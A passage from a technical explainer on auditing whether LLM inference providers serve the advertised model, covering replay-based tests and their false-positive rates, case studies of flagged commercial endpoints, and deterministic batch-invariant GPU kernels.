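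Gumbel-Max reduces the signal as well as the noise, so it does not necessarily make a better test. If positions were independent, an auditor who only counted disagreements would need about 680 positions under Gumbel-Max to detect the 8-bit weights with 95% power at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with about 420 under inverse-CDF sampling.

Activation-DiFR, the second method of Karvonen and colleagues, needs far fewer tokens. The provider multiplies the activations $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that both sides can generate, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few. The auditor does the same with the activations $\hat a$ from the replay and measures the distance

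$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert.$$

Random projections like this roughly preserve distances, so $d$ is large when the original activations are far apart. Unlike a token comparison, the distance is informative even when both sides choose the same token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an average power of 97% at false-positive rates below 1%, and 16 tokens were enough to detect the 8-bit KV cache more than 99% of the time.

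AUC can overstate how well a method detects misconfiguration. Activation-DiFR had an AUC of 0.87 for a wrong seed, even though it replays the text the provider returned and doesn't test how the provider sampled the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe a likely cause elsewhere in the paper. Their honest set mixes several hardware setups, while every misconfigured run used one H200, so a classifier can separate the two partly by hardware. At false-positive rates below 1%, the apparent detection almost disappeared.

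### Matched and mismatched hardware

How much replay helps depends on how closely the auditor's system matches the provider's, though for some models the match hardly matters. The table gives the gap in Token-DiFR that only one token in 1,000 exceeded.

| What the provider ran | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the auditor | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
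| One A100 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 4.02 |
| Four A100s | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Hugging Face on an H200 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 5.24 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 2.69 | 3.11 | 3.07 |

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the honest setups are almost indistinguishable, and both kinds of quantization differ clearly from them. An auditor could calibrate a threshold on one machine and apply it to providers using the others.

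For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest gaps on an honest provider's A100 exceed those from 4-bit weights. The test can still tell the two apart because 4-bit weights cause disagreements on 7% of tokens, compared with about 3% on the A100, and the method caps the gaps so that the frequency of disagreements counts for more than their size. The claim that over 98% of tokens match between provider and auditor also fails for this model when their systems differ. The match rate was 97% on a single A100 and 95% with Hugging Face's software, compared with 99.9% on the auditor's own setup.

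Four A100s produced about the same tail as four H200s, so the type of GPU can't be the whole explanation. Something specific to running the whole model on one A100, perhaps a particular kernel, must be responsible. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the variation comes from the mixture-of-experts design or from the software.

Mismatched hardware also means that activation records must be larger. To detect an 8-bit KV cache with a restricted AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on H200s and 7.25 bytes when the provider used an A100. *TOPLOC*'s records had to grow from 0.56 to 32 bytes per token.

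Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found similar differences between models. They replay answers with a known seed to catch compromised servers that leak information through their choice of tokens. On honest servers, 0.40% and 0.55% of tokens differed from the replay for two dense models, and 1.65% and 1.75% for two mixture-of-experts models. At least one token differed in 41% to 87% of responses.

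These rates rule out any simple alarm on individual tokens. An alarm triggered by the first token that was both very unlikely under the seed and low in the model's ranking went off in 98% to 100% of honest streams of 250 responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead used 250 honest responses to set and calibrate limits for whole responses, then accumulated evidence with a betting-based statistical test. None of 1,000 honest streams per setting triggered that alarm, although all the streams for a model resampled the same 250 responses. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the prompts, model and serving software don't change after calibration, which an auditor of someone else's endpoint usually can't ensure.

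### What happens when an honest engine is left out?

Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B out of their main honest set because they considered deviations comparable to those from an 8-bit KV cache too large to count as noise. The choice of honest set affects which faults the test can detect. When the set contained only the auditor's own setup, Token-DiFR detected every fault they tried on this model, including the change in temperature, within a few thousand tokens. When the set contained all the vLLM setups, Token-DiFR could no longer detect the temperature change. Adding the Hugging Face runs made the 8-bit KV cache hard to detect too. Token-DiFR could still detect 4-bit weights and wrong seeds in all three cases.

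The 1% false-positive rate therefore applies only to providers that run vLLM on the hardware in the pool. Qwen3-30B-A3B's outputs differed from those of the auditor's copy more often, and by larger amounts, on Hugging Face's software than with an 8-bit KV cache. A threshold that catches the 8-bit cache in every audit of 10,000 tokens would very probably flag a provider that uses Hugging Face's software in nearly every audit. Unless the contract specifies vLLM, that provider is honest, so its false-positive rate would be close to 100%.

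Even for the four vLLM setups in the pool, 1% is only an average. Most of the false alarms would probably come from the single-A100 setup, because its tail is much wider.

### A false-positive rate too small to observe

*IMMACULATE*, from February 2026, has the provider do the replay, so the weights can stay secret. While answering, the provider records the logits behind each token and each choice of expert, and sends the customer a cryptographic fingerprint of them. If the customer turns out to be an auditor, the provider must replay the calculation in 32-bit arithmetic, forcing the same tokens and experts, and prove that it did so correctly. In the prototype, the replay runs in a protected area of the processor.

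At each step, the method measures the total variation distance between the probabilities the provider served and those from the 32-bit replay. The auditor flags a response if the distance exceeds $t_1$ at more than a fraction $t_2$ of its steps. The table shows how often the distance exceeded 0.1.

| Model | bf16 (honest) | 8-bit | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
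| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | not tested |

The last two models, both mixtures of experts, are no noisier here than the dense ones. But in the seed-matched replays, mixtures of experts had three to four times as many disagreements as dense models. *IMMACULATE* forces both runs to use the same experts, so the difference between the two sets of results supports the idea that expert routing amplifies rounding errors, although they use different measures.

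Flagging individual responses is much harder than separating these averages. With thresholds strict enough for an estimated false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, the test flagged 42% to 99% of responses from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit responses. To compensate, an auditor would check 3,000 responses a day and reject the provider if more than three were flagged. If the false-positive rate really is 1 in 100,000, an honest provider would fail less than once in ten million days. A provider that cheated on a tenth of its requests, and had a 1% chance of being flagged for each one, would fail on about 35% of days.

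The researchers never saw a false positive, so they extrapolated the rate of 1 in 100,000 using *extreme value theory*, which describes how the largest values in a sample tend to behave. For a wide range of distributions, the far tail follows one family of curves. The researchers fitted a curve from that family to the most extreme honest responses and extended it to the threshold.

The data alone support a much weaker claim. The evaluation used 900 responses from each of four models. Even if there were no false positives in all 3,600, the true false-positive rate could still be about 1 in 1,200. At that rate, an honest provider would fail the daily audit about a quarter of the time. At 1 in 1,000, an honest provider would fail exactly as often as the cheating provider in the example.

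An invented case shows how much the choice of fitted curve matters. Suppose one honest response in 10 scores above 1, and one in 100 scores above 2. If the tail keeps shrinking tenfold with each additional point, one response in 100,000 will score above 5, compared with one in 2,100 if it shrinks tenfold with each doubling of the score. Extreme value theory allows both curves. In 900 responses, the first curve predicts about one score above 3 and the second predicts about two, so the auditor could not tell which curve is right.

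The published estimates are also sensitive to tuning. To choose $t_1$ and $t_2$, the researchers required the test to detect at least 5% of 8-bit responses in a separate setup stage. With that requirement, the fitted false-positive rate for Qwen3-32B was 4 in a million. When they raised the requirement to 7%, the rate rose to 60 in a million, above the 10 in a million they claim for the standard setting.

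No curve can account for hardware that is missing from the data, and all the honest runs used one type of GPU, one engine and the same split of each model across two GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues' measurements of Qwen3-30B-A3B give a rough idea of how much a hardware change can matter. On the auditor's own setup, only one token in 100,000 had a gap above 2.42. On a single A100, one token in 1,000 had a gap above 4.02. An estimate of how often gaps exceed 4.02, based on the matched runs, would therefore have been too low by a factor of more than 100. *IMMACULATE* may be less sensitive to such a change because it fixes the choice of experts, but its experiments do not test this. If the rate were 100 times the fitted one, honest and cheating providers would fail equally often.

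### What does the provider have to supply?

Replay needs the least cooperation from the provider at temperature zero. There is no random draw to reproduce, so the auditor only needs the weights and an endpoint that applies that setting. Karvonen and colleagues say in the 2026 conference version of their paper that auditors can already use replay at temperature zero on any open-weight model, and they tried it on five public providers. A dishonest provider could evade the check by serving the correct model only at temperature zero.

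To check ordinary sampled traffic, an auditor also needs the provider to accept a seed with each request and disclose how it turns the seed into random numbers. The auditor can then check any logged request later, so the provider can't answer honestly only when it expects a check. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models agree on a standard sampler, which would save auditors from writing separate replay code for each provider.

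Activation records and *IMMACULATE* also require changes to the provider's software. *IMMACULATE* stores about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models and reduced throughput by at most 1% in tests. Audited requests took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, which is practical only because so few requests are audited.

Customers of closed models can't run the replay themselves because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, they lack the weights, the seed and the full prompt, which may include hidden instructions. Song proposes that providers publish cryptographic proofs about randomly chosen steps of the computation. Each step has its own allowance for rounding and starts from the numbers the provider used, so errors from earlier steps do not build up. In calibration runs on five models, none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix multiplication fell outside its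 allowance. But with the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

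## When audits flag real services, what explains the difference?

When a test flags a commercial endpoint, the auditor knows only that its answers differ from the reference. Unlike researchers in a laboratory test, who know which endpoint runs the altered model, the auditor needs other evidence to tell whether noise, a serving choice, a bug or a substituted model caused the difference.

### Llama endpoints in 2024

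In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used model equality testing, which compares sampled answers, to check 31 endpoints for four Llama models. They flagged 11, most of them at three companies.

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai | 12 | 0 |
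| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the flags. The false-positive rate was about 1% per endpoint, so 31 endpoints that matched a reference exactly would produce 0.3 flags on average. Rounding is also an unlikely explanation, because the test used about ten answers per prompt, and detecting a typical GPU shift takes thousands.

Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could alter the output. Together.ai said it quantized models, yet all four of its endpoints passed. (The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together.ai.) Fireworks AI said it used semantic caching, which answers a request with the stored answer to a similar one. Its Llama 3.1 8B endpoint failed on coding and general instructions, but its Llama 3 8B endpoint passed both. Caching therefore explains the flag only if Fireworks treated the two models differently.

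Perplexity's answers suggest possible causes of the difference. Gao and colleagues print three continuations of a truncated book reference from Perplexity and three from the unaltered model. All three of Perplexity's name St. Martin's Press and 1988, while the unaltered model gives a different continuation each time. The researchers had asked for temperature 1, but a lower temperature or a stricter top-p would make answers repetitive in this way. A fine-tuned model might do the same.

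The size of the difference does not identify its cause, because the distance only measures how much token frequencies shift. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away from the reference, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo is from Llama 3 8B. But changing a sampling setting can add more distance than changing the model. In the earlier three-token vocabulary, with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, halving the temperature adds 0.06, while substituting a model with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15% adds 0.04. A serving choice is probably the best explanation for Perplexity, though nobody outside the company has confirmed it. There is no similar clue for the flags at Amazon, Groq and Replicate.

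Cai and colleagues later objected that copies of the same model can differ greatly even at a reputable provider, citing Together.ai. They concluded that differences between inference frameworks can lead to false results. The example is weak because Together.ai had disclosed quantization, so its difference from the reference may come from the weights rather than the framework.

A controlled experiment supports the objection better. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the first tokens of the answers with an earlier set. When they switched a local server from vLLM to Hugging Face's software without changing the model, the monitor reported a change at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. Switching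 engines thus seemed to affect the answers more than slightly lowering the temperature, perhaps because the two engines also have different defaults. Still, four of the nine providers in the 2024 audit passed every test they took, presumably with different serving software, so honest providers' stacks don't always differ enough to cause a flag.

### Five providers and an old template

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues replayed greedy answers from five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the providers were using an older chat template.

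An old prompt template is easy to mistake for altered weights. The provider's model and the auditor's copy receive differently formatted prompts, so they can disagree even if their weights and arithmetic are identical. An auditor can measure how much disagreement each precision causes by replaying answers from known 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies, but an endpoint that disagrees as much as the 4-bit copy isn't necessarily running 4-bit weights. The auditor can test whether the template is the cause by replaying the same answers with the older template. If the disagreement disappears, the weights were probably correct.

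Templates can also change during an audit. When Gao and colleagues collected their samples, Together.ai was formatting Llama 3.1 prompts with the Llama 3 template. By October 2024 it had switched to the Llama 3.1 template. An auditor comparing answers from August and October could have reported a new model when only the template had changed.

Mismatched prompts appear to be common. Parikh cites a 2026 audit of 75 OpenRouter endpoints for open models, which found that 44% of the endpoints departed from the official template, some by adding a system prompt. In the same audit, an added prompt caused model equality testing to reject honest models 67% of the time and the rank-based uniformity test to reject them 53% of the time.

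### Kimi K2 and its vendors

Developers of open models have their own reason to audit providers, because customers may blame the model for a vendor's mistakes. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test for vendors of its Kimi K2 model. It focuses on *tool calls*, which are requests that the model generates for other software to do something, such as run a search.

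EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a documentation page for an adaptation of the test, describes the procedure. The auditor sends the vendor a fixed set of conversations with tool definitions, then compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own endpoint. One score measures whether the vendor's tool calls have the required format. Another, called F1, measures whether the vendor calls tools on the same prompts as Moonshot:

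$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{prompts where both call a tool}}{\text{Moonshot's calls} + \text{the vendor's calls}}.$$

An honest vendor will not score 100% on F1, because on some prompts whether the model calls a tool depends on sampling. Suppose the model always calls a tool on 100 prompts and does so half the time on another 100. Moonshot and an honest vendor will each make about 150 calls, but only about 125 will be on the same prompts. The vendor's F1 score will be about $250/300$, or 83%.

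Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors of Kimi K2 scored only 61% to 72% similarity. Moonshot AI's results from November 15, 2025, for the later K2 Thinking model, list a similarity of "at least 73%" for its own faster Turbo endpoint. The figures come from different versions of the model, so they do not show that those vendors were worse than Turbo. A score of 72% is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the official endpoint matches itself across runs, so the tolerance for this test should come from running that endpoint against itself several times.

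The November totals are easier to judge:

| Endpoint | Tool calls | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,958 | 1,958 |
| Moonshot Turbo | 1,984 | 1,984 |
| Fireworks AI | 1,703 | 1,703 |

If responses are independent, the difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of at most about 63 from sampling alone. Turbo's difference of 26 is well within that. Fireworks made 255 fewer calls than Moonshot, more than four standard deviations, so chance is not a good explanation. But every call it did make was correctly formatted, and the totals don't show whether the cause was a setting, a template, failed requests or the weights.

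Two accounts trace many of the Kimi problems to how people ran the model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer tries to reproduce Moonshot's near-perfect tool calling on the vLLM engine and advises users to get versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. The templates come with the model files, so a vendor who downloaded the model before the update could have had the correct weights and still failed.

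The other account is Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, in which Moonshot introduces a successor to the verifier alongside its K2.6 model in 2026. Users had reported unusual benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, and the company found that misused sampling settings caused a significant share of them. Its endpoint now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. Subtler differences between the official endpoint and other providers remained, and the company describes them as widespread.

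The successor has six parts. One checks that the vendor enforces the required settings, and a vendor that fails it does not go on to the rest. The others test image input (in two parts), long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to reveal KV-cache bugs and quantization damage that short answers can hide. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Kimi also promises a public leaderboard and gives vendors early access to new models so they can find mistakes before customers do.

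The announcement gives official target scores but no tolerance around them. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the official endpoint averaged 98.4% over 32 attempts at each problem. With 960 answers, sampling adds a standard error of at most 0.4 points. A vendor that scores two points lower is probably running something differently, while a difference of half a point could easily be chance.

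A vendor's endpoint can also change over time. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored the September release of Kimi K2 at several providers. Moonshot's endpoint never triggered an alarm, while DeepInfra's did at almost every check. Their monitor compares each set of answers with the most recent baseline and resets the baseline after an alarm, so a single switch to another model would normally cause only one alarm. DeepInfra's repeated alarms suggest that its endpoint kept changing, perhaps because requests went to different hardware or software at different times.

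### A bug with the right weights

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three bugs in its own service. One was the sampling bug that produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters and obvious syntax errors in code, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Because this bug left the weights unchanged, an auditor who defined honesty by the weights alone would have had to call the endpoint honest.

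Ordinary variation makes a fault like this hard to see in benchmark scores. If a bug ruins one answer in 50 on a test where the model normally gets 80% right, the expected score falls by 1.6 points. With 500 questions, chance gives the score a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a drop of that size would not look unusual. To detect the drop 80% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, testers would need about 3,900 questions, even if they knew the normal score exactly.

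A symptom that almost never appears in a healthy service is much easier to test for. If no more than one English answer in a million normally contains a Thai character, a few such answers in a day are strong evidence of a fault. But the tester has to think of the symptom beforehand or find it in users' complaints.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested simulated sampling bugs. In one, the sampler picked uniformly at random from the model's top 32 tokens 1% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, replay with a known seed detected this bug with fairly few tokens. On the noisier Qwen3-30B-A3B, measuring the average surprise of the text worked better than replay, probably because the randomly picked tokens were often very unlikely.

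### Gateways in 2026

Parikh's October 2026 audit of 96 OpenRouter endpoints included unusually detailed follow-up. Parikh asked each endpoint for one-word answers, such as the name of a poet, and identified the known model most likely to have given them. Four endpoints did not match their advertised models. Parikh retested them four days later, compared their billed input token counts with other providers', and asked three of them about their identity and instructions.

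| Advertised model | Closest match in the audit | Extra input tokens | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 3 | Another model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 19 | Reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 12 | Newer release or added prompt |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.8 27B | 79 | Unknown |

The evidence of substitution is strongest for Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick ranked 91st of 94 known models in how likely each was to have given the endpoint's answers. On three further messages, the endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Gemma 4's providers billed the same numbers, while other Maverick providers billed 15, 40 and 21. The endpoint also identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies.

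Parikh reported the result to the provider and OpenRouter on October 14. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day, and by October 20 the endpoint was no longer listed. The evidence is hard to explain unless the endpoint was serving a different model, but it does not prove intent to deceive. A routing mistake would produce the same evidence, and a provider trying to hide the switch would have had good reason to bill Maverick's token counts.

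The Kimi K2.5 endpoint answered without reasoning, while its peers reasoned on every call. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the peers, all three that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2. Parikh thinks the endpoint was probably running the advertised model with reasoning off, but can't rule out the older Kimi K2, because both give the same answers.

The Mistral endpoint belongs to the model's own developer. It may have been serving a newer release under the old name, or running the advertised weights with an added 12-token prompt that remained even when Parikh sent a system prompt. Token counts can't show which release was served because both use the same tokenizer. The reference was also partly contaminated, since about 17% of its answers had probably come from this endpoint. Parikh replaced the reference with answers from other providers, and the mismatch remained.

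The DeepSeek endpoint narrowly failed to match the advertised model. The best match, Qwen, was only about 1.3 times as likely as DeepSeek to have given the endpoint's answer to a typical question, and in both repeat tests the best match was Grok 4.5. Two other providers billed the same 79 extra tokens and still matched DeepSeek, so if all three added the same text, that text doesn't explain the result. The endpoint's reasoning mentioned an instruction that it was "trained by Google", but models often invent such instructions. Parikh leans towards different weights as the explanation but doesn't name a substitute.

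Serving choices probably explain much of the disagreement among endpoints that matched the advertised model. Of the 15 that served DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every call, three never did, and one did on 38% of calls. Of 95 endpoints with peers, 19 billed more tokens than their peers for the same message, and 15 of those 19 matched the advertised model.

Audits of resellers are harder to interpret without follow-up of this kind. In tests for *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, even minor configuration changes made some models fail against their own references. The researchers warn that their test alone can't distinguish model substitution from hidden tools, retrieved documents or other changes to the serving software. The same caution applies to the 11 of 24 reseller endpoints that failed a fingerprint check earlier in 2026. Those resellers may well be cheating their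 customers, but a hidden system prompt could also cause an endpoint to fail.

### Suspicions with innocent explanations

In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware supplier. This account explains the alarm without a change of model, but it is Parasail's own, and the monitor could not have distinguished the hardware change from a model substitution.

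*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 downloadable model files from Ollama's official library, 291 of them quantized. Seven files each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. An earlier version of the study had compared some of them with other distributors' files and reported that Ollama's conversions were defective, but that claim was later retracted.

Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights with the library's settings, and every number matched, so the files were exactly what their recipe produces. That recipe left out *calibration*, which uses sample text to decide which rounding errors matter most. Adding calibration to one 3-billion-weight model raised its score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks across three levels of quantization. The original accusation was wrong because the reference files followed a different recipe.

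Patodiya also found a scoring error in which slow tests caused the program to mark one task as failed for every file. Correcting it reduced the number of files flagged in the first stage from 50 to 39.

### How to narrow the cause

A flag is evidence that an endpoint differs from the specification the auditor used. It says nothing about motive, and the auditor needs further checks before naming a cause. These are roughly in order of effort:

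1. Run the test on two trusted copies that use different engines, GPUs or permitted precisions. If these fail too, the flag is weak evidence about the model. Reading some of the failed answers by hand can reveal a scoring mistake.
2. Compare input token counts with other providers' for short and long messages. A constant excess points to added text or a different template, and one that varies with the wording points to another tokenizer. Equal counts don't rule out added text. Parikh found five models that knew the current date although no tokens had been billed for it.
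3. Send a system prompt. On many services it replaces the provider's default one. At the Kimi K2.5 endpoint, this cut the excess from 19 tokens to one but did not change the match, so the default prompt was not the cause.
4. Match the reasoning and sampling settings, and check that the endpoint obeys them. If it gives varied answers at temperature zero, for example, it may be ignoring the setting.
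5. Repeat the test at different hours and on later days. A difference that comes and goes with the time of day suggests load or routing, while one that begins on a certain date and stays suggests a new deployment.
6. Compare the answers with those of likely substitutes, such as the previous release, a smaller model in the same family and a quantized copy. A close match is more convincing if it stays the same in every repeat.
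7. Show the provider the evidence and ask what changed. A specific answer, such as a hardware move on a known date, can be checked against the auditor's own records.

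## Can the noise be removed or avoided altogether?

Engineers can remove the noise that server load causes by fixing the order in which kernels add numbers. This slows inference somewhat, and it helps an auditor only if the provider runs the model this way. An auditor can also avoid the noise by checking which software a machine is running instead of comparing outputs.

### Fixing the order of addition

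A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, has three operations in which a GPU adds up long rows of numbers: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines Lab designed batch-invariant kernels for all three. The other operations handle each number separately, so the batch doesn't affect their results.

*RMSNorm* rescales each token's activations to a standard size. It divides each of the $n$ numbers in a token's row by their root mean square and multiplies the result by a learned weight $w_i$:

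$$y_i = w_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

Only the sum of squares depends on order. The batch-invariant kernel gives each row to one core, which adds up the whole row. In a large batch each core handles several rows, but the order within each row stays the same. If there are fewer rows than cores, a faster kernel would split each row across several cores, while the batch-invariant one leaves the spare cores idle. The lab accepts the slowdown because small batches finish quickly anyway.

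The batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication uses the same tile size and tensor-core instruction for every batch, and it never splits a sum. This slows small batches the most, because they leave much of each tile empty.

Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, which the engine may process in one pass or in several. The result must be the same whether those tokens come from the KV cache or from the current pass. The lab solves this by writing the new tokens into the cache before the sum begins. In the earlier example with 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, the kernel then always processes 128 tokens in four blocks of 32.

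The kernel also has to split long attention sums. During decode, each request has only one new token, which is too little work to fill a GPU unless several cores share the sum. Many kernels use a fixed number of splits and divide the tokens evenly among them. With four splits and 1,000 tokens, the boundaries fall at 250, 500 and 750. If the 1,000th token is instead part of a 1,200-token prefill pass, the boundaries move to 300, 600 and 900, so fixing the number of splits doesn't keep the boundaries in place. The batch-invariant design fixes the size of each split instead. With 256-token splits, the boundaries before the 1,000th token are at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases.

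### What the first versions cost

The lab timed its kernels by requesting 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

Estimates of how much batch invariance slows matrix multiplication alone vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab put the performance loss at about 20% compared with Nvidia's library. Gond and colleagues timed the lab's kernel on a matrix size from Llama 3.1 8B and measured a peak of 194 trillion operations a second, 63% below the ordinary kernel's 527 trillion. Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case in which batch-invariant multiplication was 36 times slower. Splitting a sum among cores helps most when the sum is long and there are few outputs to compute in parallel, so the slowdown from never splitting depends heavily on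 the shape of the matrices.

SGLang's developers added a deterministic mode in September 2025. LMSYS reports that the mode took 34% longer than normal on average with the two faster attention kernels, again on Qwen3-8B. The developers also made the engine cut long prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens. In the earlier example of two 6,000-token prompts, the first piece now contains all of one prompt and 2,048 tokens of the other. At launch, the mode supported only dense models on one or two GPUs, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

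vLLM has its own mode, which was still in beta in November 2026. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page, it runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onward, on AMD's Instinct GPUs and on Intel's. The developers have tested it on models that include DeepSeek-V3, several sizes of Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When a model runs on several GPUs, the mode adds their partial sums in a fixed order and switches off some faster ways of combining them.

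A server in one of these modes uses the slower kernels for every request. Gond and colleagues measured the effect in SGLang with 11 requests in progress. In normal operation, the server produced 931 tokens a second. When just one request needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the batch-invariant kernels, and total throughput fell to 415 tokens a second.

### Keeping the fast kernels

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues published in January 2026, generates text with ordinary kernels and then checks it. Rounding rarely changes a token, so most of the fast output is already right. After every 32 to 64 tokens, the software reruns them through the model in one pass of fixed size. The fixed size keeps the rounding consistent, and the software treats the result of this pass as official.

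Suppose the first three tokens agree with the check and the fourth does not. The software keeps the first three, takes the fourth from the check and regenerates the rest. It also replaces the KV cache entries with those from the check, because otherwise rounding errors from the fast pass could affect later tokens even if every earlier token had matched.

Checking more tokens at once is more efficient per token but wastes more work when one of them differs. The software had to regenerate about 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. It therefore checks short stretches from several requests in the same pass. When every request needed a repeatable answer, the software regenerated 0.3% of tokens for ordinary chats and 11% for long scientific documents. Requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check.

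CoRun (Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) is meant for servers on which every request must be repeatable. Most ordinary kernels are position-invariant, so CoRun can keep them as long as the batch size stays fixed. It always runs decode with 256 rows and fills the unused ones with dummy tokens. It processes each prompt alone and ties the random numbers for sampling to the request instead of its place in the batch. During decode, it also stops the attention kernel from splitting its sums, because those splits can depend on the lengths of the other requests.

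CoRun processed between 15% and 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three large open models. With only one active request, however, padding the batch to more than 64 rows made it slower than vLLM's mode, so it suits busy servers. The repeatability test covered only 32 prompts per model and at most eight output tokens per prompt, but the researchers compared log probabilities to the last bit, which reveals differences far too small to change a token.

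In November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) presented the newest of these systems, Detent, in *DETENT*. They observe that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves. Batch dependence comes from the code that selects a kernel and its settings, because this code uses the batch size. For attention in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the selection code computes 8,076 intermediate values, and fixing three of them stops the batch from affecting the choice. A tuning program then takes 10 to 20 minutes to find the fastest fixed values for the traffic the provider expects.

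The table uses published results to show how long each system takes relative to normal serving. Where a paper reports throughput, the figure is the inverse. The vLLM and CoRun figures are for one decode step with 32 requests, and the last two rows come from tests on four H100s with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| System | Time relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, 2025 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
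| SGLang's mode, developers' test, 2025 | 1.34 on average |
| SGLang's mode, LLM-42 researchers' test | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| LLM-42, 2% of requests repeatable | 1.03 |
| vLLM's mode, CoRun researchers' test | 4.6 |
| CoRun | 1.7 |
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes, Detent researchers' test | 1.67 to 10.3 |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 |

The figures for the engines' own modes range so widely partly because of queues. Xin and colleagues sent requests at rates up to the maximum a normal server could handle. A slower server falls behind at those rates, so its requests spend much of their time waiting. A single decode step in SGLang's mode took 1.36 to 2.00 times as long as normal on the five multi-GPU setups they timed, which is much closer to the 2025 figures.

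Detent's low overhead also depends on accurate tuning. When Xin and colleagues used values tuned for chats on a stream of long documents, one test took 4.17 times as long as with the right values. They also compared Detent with their own adaptation of LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang. LLM-42's typical response took 15 to 20% longer than Detent's even when only 2% of LLM-42's requests were repeatable, and four to five times as long when all of them were. This conflicts with Gond and colleagues' description of LLM-42's slowdown at higher shares as modest. LLM-42 had slightly higher total throughput than Detent on long documents when at most 20% of requests were repeatable.

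### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels alone don't guarantee the same result on different numbers of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues solve this with *tree-based invariant kernels*. These arrange every long sum as a fixed binary tree, adding neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, and so on. The same tree covers the additions within each GPU and between GPUs.

The row 256, 1, 1, 1 shows how this works when every step rounds to bf16. The tree is $(256+1)+(1+1)$. On one GPU, the first pair rounds to 256 and the second gives 2, for a total of 258. Two GPUs each add one pair, then exchange the results and also get 258. Four GPUs each hold one number, but they add the same pairs before combining the results, so the total is still 258.

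The researchers implemented these kernels in vLLM and got bit-identical results across different numbers of GPUs. That would let an auditor with one or two GPUs check a provider that spreads the same model over eight, as long as both use these kernels. By themselves, CoRun and Detent each guarantee identical results only while the number of GPUs stays fixed.

### Different chips and software versions

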